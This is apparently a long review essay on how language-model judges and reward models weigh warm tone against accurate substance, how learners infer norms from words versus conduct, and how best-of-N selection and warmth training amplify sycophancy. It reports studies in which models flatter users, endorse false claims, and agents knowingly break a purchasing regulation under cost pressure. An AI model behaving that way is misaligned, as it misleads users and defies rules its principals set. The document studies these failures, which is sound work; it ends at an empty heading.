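A reward model returns only a score, so researchers have to infer from many scores whether the model missed an error or gave it too little weight. A language-model judge can also answer questions. If it prefers the warm reply that approves taking ibuprofen with warfarin, you can ask it separately which reply gives safer advice. A wrong answer suggests that it didn't recognise the danger, while a right answer suggests that it could recognise it but gave more weight to tone.

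Accuracy on conflict pairs doesn't distinguish failing to notice an error from noticing it but failing to act on it. Suppose two judges each pick the reply with better substance in 60 of 100 conflict pairs, and both choose by tone whenever they miss the error. The first notices the error in 60 pairs and always acts on it. The second notices it in 90 pairs but acts on it only two thirds of the time. Giving both judges a medical reference that revealed every error would raise the first judge's score to 100, but the second's only to 67.

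### When models recognise a cue but don't use it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured recognition and use separately in 13 language models. They built 500 scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where something is or when an event will happen. In the central test, one source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim the model supported. They then swapped the two records, changing nothing else.

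The effect of the swap is the percentage of cases in which a model backs a claim when the claim's source has the better record, minus the percentage when the source has the worse one. These results come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
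| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All seven models could almost always identify the better record. When a swap made that record support the other claim, GPT-6 Sol always switched to that claim, while the swap made no overall difference to Qwen3.8-27B's choices.

Zhang and colleagues don't count either claim as correct, because nothing in these scenarios settles the dispute. But if only two answers are possible and the sources differ only in their records, the better source's claim is seven times as likely to be true, so a judge trying to be right should always choose it. Qwen3.5-27B responded much more to the order of the reports than to the sources' records. Order changed its choices by 43.7 points.

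Asking a model which source has the better record draws its attention to the records, which it may not compare otherwise. The researchers tested this by adding material to the scenarios. The table shows the effect of the swap, in percentage points, across all 500 scenarios.

| Added material | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
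| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a rule for weighing evidence | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped, and organising them added little. The largest gain came from giving the models a rule for weighing the evidence, but this didn't work for every model. In Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of the swap never exceeded 0.6 points, although the rule did make the model more sensitive to whether two reports rested on independent evidence.

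The MT-Bench judge prompt lists accuracy among several factors but does not specify how much each should count. Telling a judge that a dangerous error outweighs any difference in manner might work better than reminding it to consider accuracy.

Recognition can also be partial. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly more than 99% of the time but recovered both sources' exact scores in only 54.5% of trials. Similarly, a judge of chatbot replies could know which reply contains the worse error without knowing how bad that error is, and would then struggle to weigh it sensibly against tone.

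### From text to internal state to answer

A judge's answers show only what it can report. Laubrock also examined models' internal states, splitting the judge's side of the lens model into two steps. The language model first turns the text into an internal state and then turns that state into an answer, and judgments can go wrong at either step.

Laubrock studied six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The main task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text, such as a chat message, part of a newspaper article or a summary of a textbook chapter. Laubrock used linear probes to measure how much information about authorship the models' internal states contained. To score the answers, Laubrock compared the probabilities each model gave to the words for "AI" and "human", which yields a graded judgment even when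 a model gives nearly every text the same label.

The measure of sensitivity, *d′*, is zero when a judge can't tell AI text from human text and negative when the judge tends to rank them the wrong way round. A judge with a *d′* of 1 would correctly rank a pair of texts, one AI and one human, 76% of the time.

The probes had a median *d′* of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper texts and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The *d′* of the models' own answers was often close to zero. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper texts, ranking only about 24% of pairs correctly. On average, post-training lowered the answers' *d′* by 0.34, roughly the difference between ranking 60% of pairs correctly and guessing. It fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons.

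For chat messages, most post-trained models used real cues in the wrong direction. They took long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs. Qwen3's matching index *G* from the lens model was −.61, so its cue weights were largely the opposite of the correct ones.

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but some of these models' answers did not. With post-training, the *d′* of Apertus 1.5 8B's answers rose from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest measurable value, and that of OLMo 2 7B's answers rose from 0.80 to 3.10. Before post-training, these two models may have judged whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly,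 so post-training could not improve their answers.

A small amount of training can change how a model uses what it represents. In a further experiment, Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on about 2,000 news texts with correct authorship labels, mixed into 20,000 ordinary conversations. Its *d′* on the newspaper texts reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 after training with random labels. But its *d′* on chat messages fell to −0.58, because the features that distinguish AI from human news don't distinguish AI from human chat in the same way. A judge trained on replies in which warmth usually accompanied accuracy could go wrong for the same reason when warmth and accuracy conflict.

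A successful probe shows only that information about the answer is available. Classifiers based on simple word counts separated the texts about as well as the probes did. Probes also learn from labelled examples, which the models didn't have when they first answered.

Zhang and colleagues and Laubrock give good reason to test recognition and use separately, since a judge can do well at one and badly at the other. But they didn't vary tone, so their results don't show whether a judge that prefers a warm, harmful reply has recognised the harm, or how often tone overrides that recognition. To find out, a researcher could train a probe to detect unsafe advice in both warm and curt replies, then check whether the judge's verdicts agree with the probe when the unsafe reply is the warm one.

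### Same qualities, different winners

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar split to chatbot replies. They showed 21 judges 50,013 pairs and asked which reply was better overall. In separate requests, they asked how the replies compared on each of 87 attributes, including correctness, detail and empathy. They excluded two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the replies. Among the rest, judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

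Judges disagreed about substance much more than that average suggests. When they chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Some conflicting verdicts may therefore arise because one judge misses an error, rather than because the judges weight tone differently.

Cao and colleagues then fitted a formula to each judge's verdicts to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. The formula works like *aT* + *bS*, but with 87 attributes instead of two. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These weights describe its choices among existing replies, in which empathy may accompany other good qualities, so they don't prove that the model would accept harmful advice because it was kind.

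The researchers also kept the judges' attribute comparisons but changed the weights to fit reference labels drawn from human preferences, AI preferences and benchmarks. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Judged by those labels, the comparisons contained useful information that the judges underused in their own verdicts.

### Changing the tone but not the content

Experiments with rewritten text give better evidence about tone. For *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 500 conflict pairs from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. They had a language model rewrite the wrong answers to sound assertive and the right answers to sound tentative.

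Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The judges therefore seldom preferred a confident wrong answer in these pairs. However, TruthfulQA dates from 2022, so the judges may have learned many of its answers in training. A confident tone may influence them more when the errors are less familiar.

The same judges were right 86.4%, 78.9% and 86.2% of the time on a set of science questions that tests for a preference for positive language. The set comes from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), whose rewriting prompt specifies a "positive and confident tone", so the test doesn't separate warmth from confidence. Yin and colleagues didn't include a condition with neutral wording, so we can't tell how many of the errors tone caused.

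Warning the judges about the bias raised Claude's accuracy on the science questions to 90.8% and Gemma's to 81.2%, but left gpt-oss's at about 86%. Since the warning contained no scientific facts, Claude and Gemma must already have been able to answer some of the questions they had got wrong. They may have given tone less weight after the warning, or checked the claims more carefully.

The most direct example of a judge recognising an error without acting on it comes from Yin and colleagues, who tested Claude on wrong answers accompanied by fake academic references. Claude chose the right answer only 78.8% of the time. They then asked it to check its own verdicts for bias. When this review failed, Claude had typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The review corrected only 28 of its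 106 errors, while warning it in advance corrected 62.

Claude may have noticed the falsehoods only when it reviewed its verdicts, so this doesn't prove that it ignored a known error the first time. A citation is also more than tone, because a genuine one gives the reader a reason to believe the claim.

Tone may have more influence when quality is a matter of degree. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a confident version and a hedged version of each of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, keeping the scientific content the same. Six language models reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

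| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average scores (confident, hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 |

These differences in average score are small, but they can decide borderline cases. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept the confident version and reject the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and do the reverse for 2.8%. Yet its scores for the original papers agreed more closely with human reviewers' scores than those of the other five reviewers did.

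Part of this preference could be reasonable, since authors use hedges to show how certain they are. The hedged versions also had unusually many hedges, with 13.6 per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The reviewers therefore seem mainly to penalise heavy hedging, with a smaller reward for sounding sure. In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered every reviewer's scores, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

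Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared versions of the same paper, so they didn't test whether a confident bad paper can beat a hedged good one. Yin and colleagues tested such conflicts, but mostly with facts the judges could recognise. Neither experiment varied the size of the error, so neither shows the rate at which judges trade substance for tone.

A judge's explanation may not reveal whether tone influenced its score. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a small Llama model gave a score of 1 to a job candidate who said they try to take feedback constructively and "see it as a chance to grow". The model cited a lack of detail. The tentative "I try to" may have lowered the score, but the answer does lack detail, so we can't tell from this example which mattered.

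### Judges that penalise warmth

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), adding an emotional tone to one reply in a pair changed 17 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, depending on the judge. The reply with the added emotion tended to lose votes.

A scoring method can also treat warmth itself as a fault. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, counts it as a sign of sycophancy when a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, gives advice indirectly or accepts the user's framing. Pulipaka and colleagues compared ELEPHANT with the FIGS judge, which scores sycophancy and acknowledgement separately.

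They had a language model write 50 pairs of replies to requests for advice. The replies in each pair were meant to share the same warm opening and reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the evidence supported, while the other sided with the user regardless. The table shows how often each scorer flagged the replies as sycophantic.

| Scorer | Supported conclusion | Siding with the user |
|---|---|---|
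| ELEPHANT, acknowledging feelings | 100% | 96% |
| ELEPHANT, accepting the user's framing | 10% | 88% |
| ELEPHANT, indirect advice | 0% | 0% |
| FIGS, sycophancy | 0% | 96% |

ELEPHANT's first scorer accurately identified warm language but wrongly counted it as evidence of sycophancy, even in a reply that disagreed with the user.

Some paired replies differ in more than their conclusions. In one example, a parent asks about refusing to let unvaccinated grandparents hold a newborn, and the reply that sides with the parent also says, "You are an incredible parent." The FIGS judge may have flagged the flattery rather than the unsupported conclusion.

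In a follow-up, Pulipaka and colleagues also varied the delivery. The model wrote 50 replies in each of six styles, and the replies in five of those styles were meant to reach the supported conclusion.

| Style of reply | FIGS, sycophancy | ELEPHANT, acknowledging feelings | ELEPHANT, accepting the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and correct | 6% | 94% | 70% |
| Cold and correct | 10% | 8% | 76% |
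| Direct instructions, correct | 10% | 18% | 80% |
| Gentle suggestions, correct | 0% | 52% | 84% |
| Correct, building on the user's goal | 10% | 42% | 96% |
| Flattering agreement | 82% | 100% | 96% |

The first ELEPHANT scorer flagged 8% of correct replies when the delivery was cold and 94% when it was warm. In terms of *aT* + *bS*, this scorer's weight on tone is negative and its weight on substance is almost zero. The framing scorer had distinguished the earlier pairs well, but here it flagged correct replies that built on the user's goal as often as it flagged flattery.

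The FIGS judge flagged three of the 50 warm, correct replies as sycophantic and five of the 50 cold ones, so there is no sign that warmth raised its sycophancy score. On separate conversations, its agreement with human labels was .63 for sycophancy and .66 for acknowledgement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while people agreed with each other at about .60. The same team designed the judge and these tests, so replies from an independent team would be stronger evidence.

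A developer who selected replies using ELEPHANT's scores could end up with a cold chatbot. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write 200 replies that avoided sympathy, gave orders and challenged the user's assumptions. ELEPHANT flagged only 2.5% of them for acknowledging feelings. On FIGS, 93.5% passed the test for sycophancy, but 56.5% failed the test for acknowledgement. One of the replies was to a user who was grieving for a fiancée's father and had just found affectionate emails that suggested an affair. It included the instruction "Delete nothing, block nobody, investigate nothing" and ignored the grief.

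The same problem appeared when the researchers told chatbots to prioritise accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its acknowledgement failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A judge that scored only sycophancy would have recorded a clear improvement. When the researchers also asked for proportionate warmth, the rates were 24.9% for sycophancy and 0.9% for acknowledgement, but they had tuned that prompt to do well on their own test.

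## How norm learners combine words, approval and conduct

People who hire raters or prompt language-model judges usually tell them what to judge, but newcomers to an office have to work out most of the rules themselves. Suppose the staff of one office say, politely and often, that everyone should report errors. When somebody does, the staff thank that person, then stop inviting them to lunch and meetings. A newcomer who finds a mistake in a client's invoice has to decide whether the staff want people to report errors or keep quiet about them.

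Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or not, backed by sanctions that people can observe. In this office the classification and the sanctions conflict, because public statements favour reporting errors but colleagues punish people who do it. Which rule the newcomer should learn depends on its purpose, though the newcomer can learn both. The practised rule is better for predicting how colleagues will react, and a newcomer who doesn't learn it will be surprised by the punishment. The stated rule may be a better guide to what the owners want and is certainly better for the client, since a newcomer who learns only the practised rule will help to hide errors.

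### Treating every signal as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) sets out a general way to learn what people want from instructions, corrections, praise and actions. It treats each signal as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people tend to choose whatever leads to the behaviour they value most. The options can be implicit. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping.

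The learner needs to know what the options were and which behaviour each one stands for. "Avoid the rug", for example, stands for every route that misses the rug. The probability that a person with reward function *r* gives the signal *c* is then

P(*c* | *r*) = e^(β*r*(*c*)) / Σ e^(β*r*(*c*′)),

where *r*(*c*) is how much the person values the behaviour that *c* stands for, and the sum covers all the options. The number β is how reliably people choose the option they value most. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models. To combine several signals, the learner multiplies their probabilities, giving each kind of signal its own β.

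Suppose the staff in the office want errors either reported or kept quiet, and that the behaviour they want is worth 1 to them and the other 0. A signal is then e^β times as likely if they want the behaviour it favours as if they want the other. Each signal therefore moves the log odds by its β, so β is the signal's weight.

The newcomer starts out undecided, hears five colleagues endorse reporting, and sees colleagues freeze out two people who reported something.

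| β for an endorsement | β for freezing someone out | Log odds that staff want reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 5% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the conclusion depends entirely on how reliable the newcomer assumes each signal to be. The formula doesn't supply these reliabilities, so someone has to set or estimate them, for instance by checking which signals have predicted how colleagues later behaved.

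Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the signals are independent once we know what people want. If all five colleagues were repeating a line from the staff handbook, their endorsements should count as one. If every β is 1, counting them that way lowers the probability that staff want reports from 95% to 27%.

Combining the signals also assumes that they all reflect one reward function. Managers may want mistakes reported while the colleagues who made them do not. A newcomer who pooled their signals would infer a single set of staff wishes that doesn't exist. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that most systems have several stakeholders and that how to combine their preferences ethically is an open problem.

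### When praise is only courtesy

If people in the office thank everyone for everything, their thanks are no evidence of what they want, and the correct β for praise is zero. A newcomer who assumes a β of 1 will multiply the odds that reporting is welcome by 2.7 after each thank-you. Ten thank-yous multiply the odds by about 22,000, so the newcomer becomes much more confident without learning anything about whether reporting is welcome.

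In the formula's terms, the newcomer assumes the wrong set of options. If good manners rule out criticism, "thank you" was the only remark available, and the speaker would have said it whatever they wanted. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit options are risky because the learner never observes them and may guess them wrongly.

Courtesy usually leaves people some choice about whether to say thank you. Suppose colleagues say it for 95% of the things they welcome and 80% of the things they resent. Thanks are then only 1.2 times as likely when they welcome something, but silence is four times as likely when they resent it. A single β can't capture this difference, because in the two-option calculation it gives favourable and unfavourable signals equal weight. The learner would need to treat kindness as a separate motive, as the listener does in Yoon and colleagues' model.

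Praise also depends on what people expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies which found that people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does relative to their expectations. Similarly, "Well done" to someone in their first week at a job may mean only that they did better than expected.

The kind of signal people choose can be informative too. A person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or explain the problem, and Jeon et al. suggest treating that as a choice in its own right. Colleagues who dislike error reports could argue openly against the rule, but they withdraw from the people who follow it. This suggests that open opposition would harm them in some way, perhaps because management backs the rule. The stated rule may therefore have more force than their withdrawal suggests.

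### Turning sentiment into reward

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built learners that treat the tone of a message as evidence of what the speaker values. They first had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could write any message to the learner.

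The simplest artificial learner, which the researchers called "literal", handled a message in three steps.

1. Standard software scored how positive or negative the words were, and the researchers multiplied the result by 30. "Keep it up excellent" scored +17 and "Not a good move" −10.
2. The learner worked out what the message was about. Praise and criticism referred to the shapes the robot had just collected, "top left would have been better" to the shapes in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" to yellow shapes.
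3. A regression adjusted the estimated value of those shapes to fit the score.

Suppose the robot collects equal numbers of pink squares and blue circles, and the teacher's first message is "Keep it up excellent". The literal learner's estimates for both shapes rise from 0 to about 16, although nothing in the game was worth more than 10. If the teacher had written "The light-blue squares are high valued", which scores +13, the estimate for those squares would have risen only to about 13. The second message is more informative but raises the estimate less because it is less enthusiastic. The learner also assumed the same amount of random error in every message, so it did not adjust for teachers who praise effusively.

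A teacher who exaggerates the value of every shape equally does little harm, because the learner only has to identify the best shapes. Indiscriminate praise does more harm, because a learner told "excellent" after a poor round will raise its estimates for the shapes it has just collected and keep collecting them.

A "pragmatic" version also treated messages with no detectable sentiment, such as "pink circles", as approval, and lowered its estimates for anything the teacher hadn't mentioned. The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict the values directly from the messages and the robot's actions. They then paired 148 new human teachers with the three artificial learners.

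| Learner | Average score, as % of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Human (from the earlier experiment) | 44.3 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Literal | 34.7 |

The pragmatic learner did almost as well as the human learners, even though the humans could also see their score after each round. Part of its improvement may have come from not taking a flat tone at face value, but Sumers and colleagues tested its two rules together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In a separate test on one kind of message at a time, it scored 58.2 from descriptions of what was valuable and 50.4 from praise and criticism.

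These teachers had little reason to be insincere, because their bonus depended on the learner's score. The office staff want to teach the newcomer but also to get along with one another, so a learner that did well in the game could do badly in the office.

### Adults who preach one thing and practise another

Children often have to learn from adults who don't follow their own advice. In experiments that James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published in 1970, children watched an adult who preached either generosity or greed and then either gave some winnings to charity or kept them. The children's own donations followed what the adult did, and the preaching had little effect. But in a similar experiment with 54 kindergarten and 54 sixth-grade children, neither the adult's words nor behaviour had a significant effect on donations.

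Words can also matter more than conduct. Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967), in *Preaching and Practicing*, varied whether an adult taught children a strict or a lenient standard for rewarding themselves, and which standard the adult followed. The teaching influenced the children more than the adult's example did, possibly because the adult was telling them which standard to use rather than praising a virtue in general. An instruction from someone entitled to set the rules should get a higher β than general praise of a virtue.

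In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that learners should give more weight to conduct because people can benefit from spreading beliefs they don't hold. Learners should look for acts that people would have reason to avoid if they didn't hold the belief. Someone who says that a mushroom is safe and then eats it is more convincing than someone who only says so. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays and used them to help explain how religious beliefs spread.

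Suppose 60% of managers who want errors reported would publicly admit a serious mistake of their own, and 10% of managers who don't want errors reported would do the same. The admission is then six times as likely from a manager who wants errors reported. A speech praising the reporting policy would be much weaker evidence, because managers who don't want errors reported would give one almost as readily. Admitting to a typing error would also be weaker evidence than admitting to a serious mistake, because it risks almost nothing. Even a risky act is evidence only of what someone believes or wants, so a person who eats a mushroom to show that it is safe may be sincere and wrong.

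### Infants and inconsistent helpers

To learn a norm from conduct, a newcomer has to make sense of people who don't always behave the same way. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested whether infants can do this. In three online experiments, 141 infants watched puppet shows in which a bear dropped its ball and a rabbit either gave it back or ran off with it. The researchers then showed the infants two rabbits side by side and measured how long the infants looked at each.

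| Experiment | Infants | Share of looking time on the more helpful rabbit | Infants who looked longer at that rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rabbits consistent | 24 | 61% | 22 |
| One rabbit changes on its last act | 48 | 54% | 27 |
| One rabbit changes after its first act | 69 | 52% | 35 |

In the experiments with an inconsistent rabbit, either that rabbit helped four times out of five and the other always hindered, or it helped once out of five and the other always helped. An infant who averaged each rabbit's acts would still have seen a large difference between them.

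When the odd act came last, infants looked at the more helpful rabbit for 12.0 seconds and the other for 9.6. This difference was significant in the planned analysis, but the share of looking time spent on the more helpful rabbit was not significantly above half. When the odd act came first, infants showed no significant preference in any analysis. The 95% confidence interval for that share was 47% to 57%, so a weak preference is possible, but one as strong as the average for consistent rabbits is unlikely.

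Inconsistency may not be the only reason for the difference, because the order of the acts also varied. The consistent rabbits took turns, while in the other experiments each rabbit performed all its acts before the next one appeared, which the researchers chose to make the task easier. Infants also showed no clear sign of noticing when a rabbit changed its behaviour at the end, so they may have ignored the change rather than weighed it.

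The infants gave no extra weight to bad acts, unlike many adults in the experiments on traits. The difficulty may last for years. Woo and colleagues describe a study in which six- and eight-year-olds reliably distinguished inconsistent characters from consistently kind and unkind ones, but four-year-olds did not. All these studies set one act against another, so they don't show how young children weigh acts against words.

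### Language models as newcomers

Researchers don't yet seem to have tested a language model in a situation like the office, where people endorse a rule and then punish those who follow it. Some researchers have recently studied a different question. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), for example, groups of language-model agents develop their own norms while playing games about contributing to a common good.

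The closest experiment gives models a stated rule and reasons to ignore it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command without mentioning penalties, ten of the twelve models always complied. Adding that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400 cut compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while several other models still complied every time.

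Managers' demands, pressure from employees and news of what had happened to other agents also caused large failures. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning, so it had usually noticed the rule. But the prompt also told the assistant to be careful about costs. A model that chose the cheap supplier may have been following that instruction, rather than concluding that the company's real norm was to break the law. Also, no one in the main scenario punished an assistant for obeying.

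Models also start with their own defaults. *SCENE* (2026) placed six models in group chats with unwritten conventions. All six broke a convention of formal address more often than one of informal address, by 27 to 44 percentage points. A model with a strong enough default can miss a local norm even when everyone's words and conduct agree.

Shunning is also harder to interpret than an explicit reprimand. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a group of models shared its reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, and otherwise answered "No response." Newcomers that could only look back over earlier debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a leading model. Extra components for inferring norms helped, but newcomers that followed the rule better also copied more of the group's irrelevant habits. Using examples of what the group had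 punished reduced this copying but did not end it. In the office, a newcomer that copied everything would praise error reports and shun the people who made them.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes sanctions as signals that show everyone who sees or hears about them what is normal. The models that Li and colleagues tested made limited use of such signals. Their beliefs about the hidden rule improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they watched others behave acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this imaginary rule 173 times without punishment, but revised this belief only after its own move drew a penalty.

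Inferring the rule was harder than following it. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its errands without a violation in 44.0% of test episodes when it had to work out the rule, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. Human participants more often said they had learned from watching others, or from both others' experience and their own. Training a small model on related tasks raised its success with new rules from zero to 13.7% at best, but the model still barely revised its beliefs after watching others. In an office that punishes people for reporting errors, such a model might learn this only after it reported an error and lost its own lunch invitations.

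## What training on tone does to a model, and ways to reduce its weight

A preference for tone that is barely noticeable when a reward model compares two replies can have a large effect when the model chooses among many. Developers use reward models this way both to train chatbots and to select their answers to questions.

### How selection amplifies a small bias

In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N replies to the same question and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the score is 0.5*T* + *S*, where tone (*T*) has half the weight of substance (*S*). The chatbot can phrase the same advice in many ways, but what it knows about ibuprofen and warfarin changes little from one reply to the next. Suppose, then, that tone and substance are uncorrelated across its replies, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

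If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 replies will score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives √(2 ln N) as an upper limit for this lead among N replies, so it grows slowly as N increases. Most of the lead comes from tone. On average, the winner is 4.2 units better than a typical reply in tone and only 0.5 units better in substance. A reward model that ignored tone would have selected a reply 1.2 units better in substance.

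Substance still improves in this example. It would get worse if the chatbot's warmer replies tended to be less accurate, with a correlation between warmth and accuracy below −.5.

A reward model can also do well at comparing two replies but badly at choosing the best from a large sample. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct replies and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose correct replies score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because they vary more in tone. A correct reply outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time, but if the chatbot writes 32 of each, an incorrect reply gets the top score about 84% of the time.

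Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(*kr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *k* is larger when developers let the chatbot drift further from its starting point. In the earlier example, the warm, harmful reply A scored about 0.85 higher than reply B. A chatbot that started by giving each reply half the time would give A 70% of the time with *k* at 1, and 99% with *k* at 5. If it had started by giving A once in 1,000 times, training with *k* at 5 would raise that to about 7%.

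Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested amplification with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement as N grew. On the others, where the reward model favored corrections, it produced less. The experiment supports the account of amplification but doesn't show how much warm wording contributes, because agreeing with a false claim is a matter of substance.

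### Training models on warm text

A developer can also make a chatbot warmer without a reward model, by training it on warm replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on the rewritten replies.

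The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. In one example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model replied with an invitation to explore the mystery together and the claim that declassified documents supported the idea of an escape.

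Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the original models'.

| Question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.4 |
| With any emotional remark | 8.9 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

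The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse-affected models and conditions, since the average for unmodified questions was 7.4. The pattern is still worrying in cases like a patient in pain who writes "I think ibuprofen is fine", because the message combines distress with a mistake.

The warm models had not simply become less capable. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

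As a further control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. If training on these conversations were enough to cause the warm models' increase in errors, the cold models should have shown a similar increase.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this explanation. Its controls suggest that much of the damage comes from the conversations, which differ from the models' earlier training data, and less from the warm rewriting. Both results could be right, because a cold style is direct and concise, which may improve accuracy and so hide harm caused by the conversations. A fairer control would train on the original replies, without a warm or cold rewrite.

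The warmth study suggests that developers can't separate tone from substance just by holding the content of their training examples constant. The rewriter was instructed to change only the style, but the models trained on the rewrites made different claims. People who write warmly may also tend to avoid contradicting others, so training a model to be warm may also train it to avoid contradiction. The rewrites may also have changed some of the content, since the researchers checked only 50 of them against the originals.

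Ibrahim and colleagues didn't use a reward model, so their results can't show how much weight a reward model gives to tone, or what happens when a chatbot is trained to maximize its score. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* comes closer to showing this. In that paper, reinforcement learning for empathy made models more empathic but weakened their recall of facts and their honesty about beliefs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

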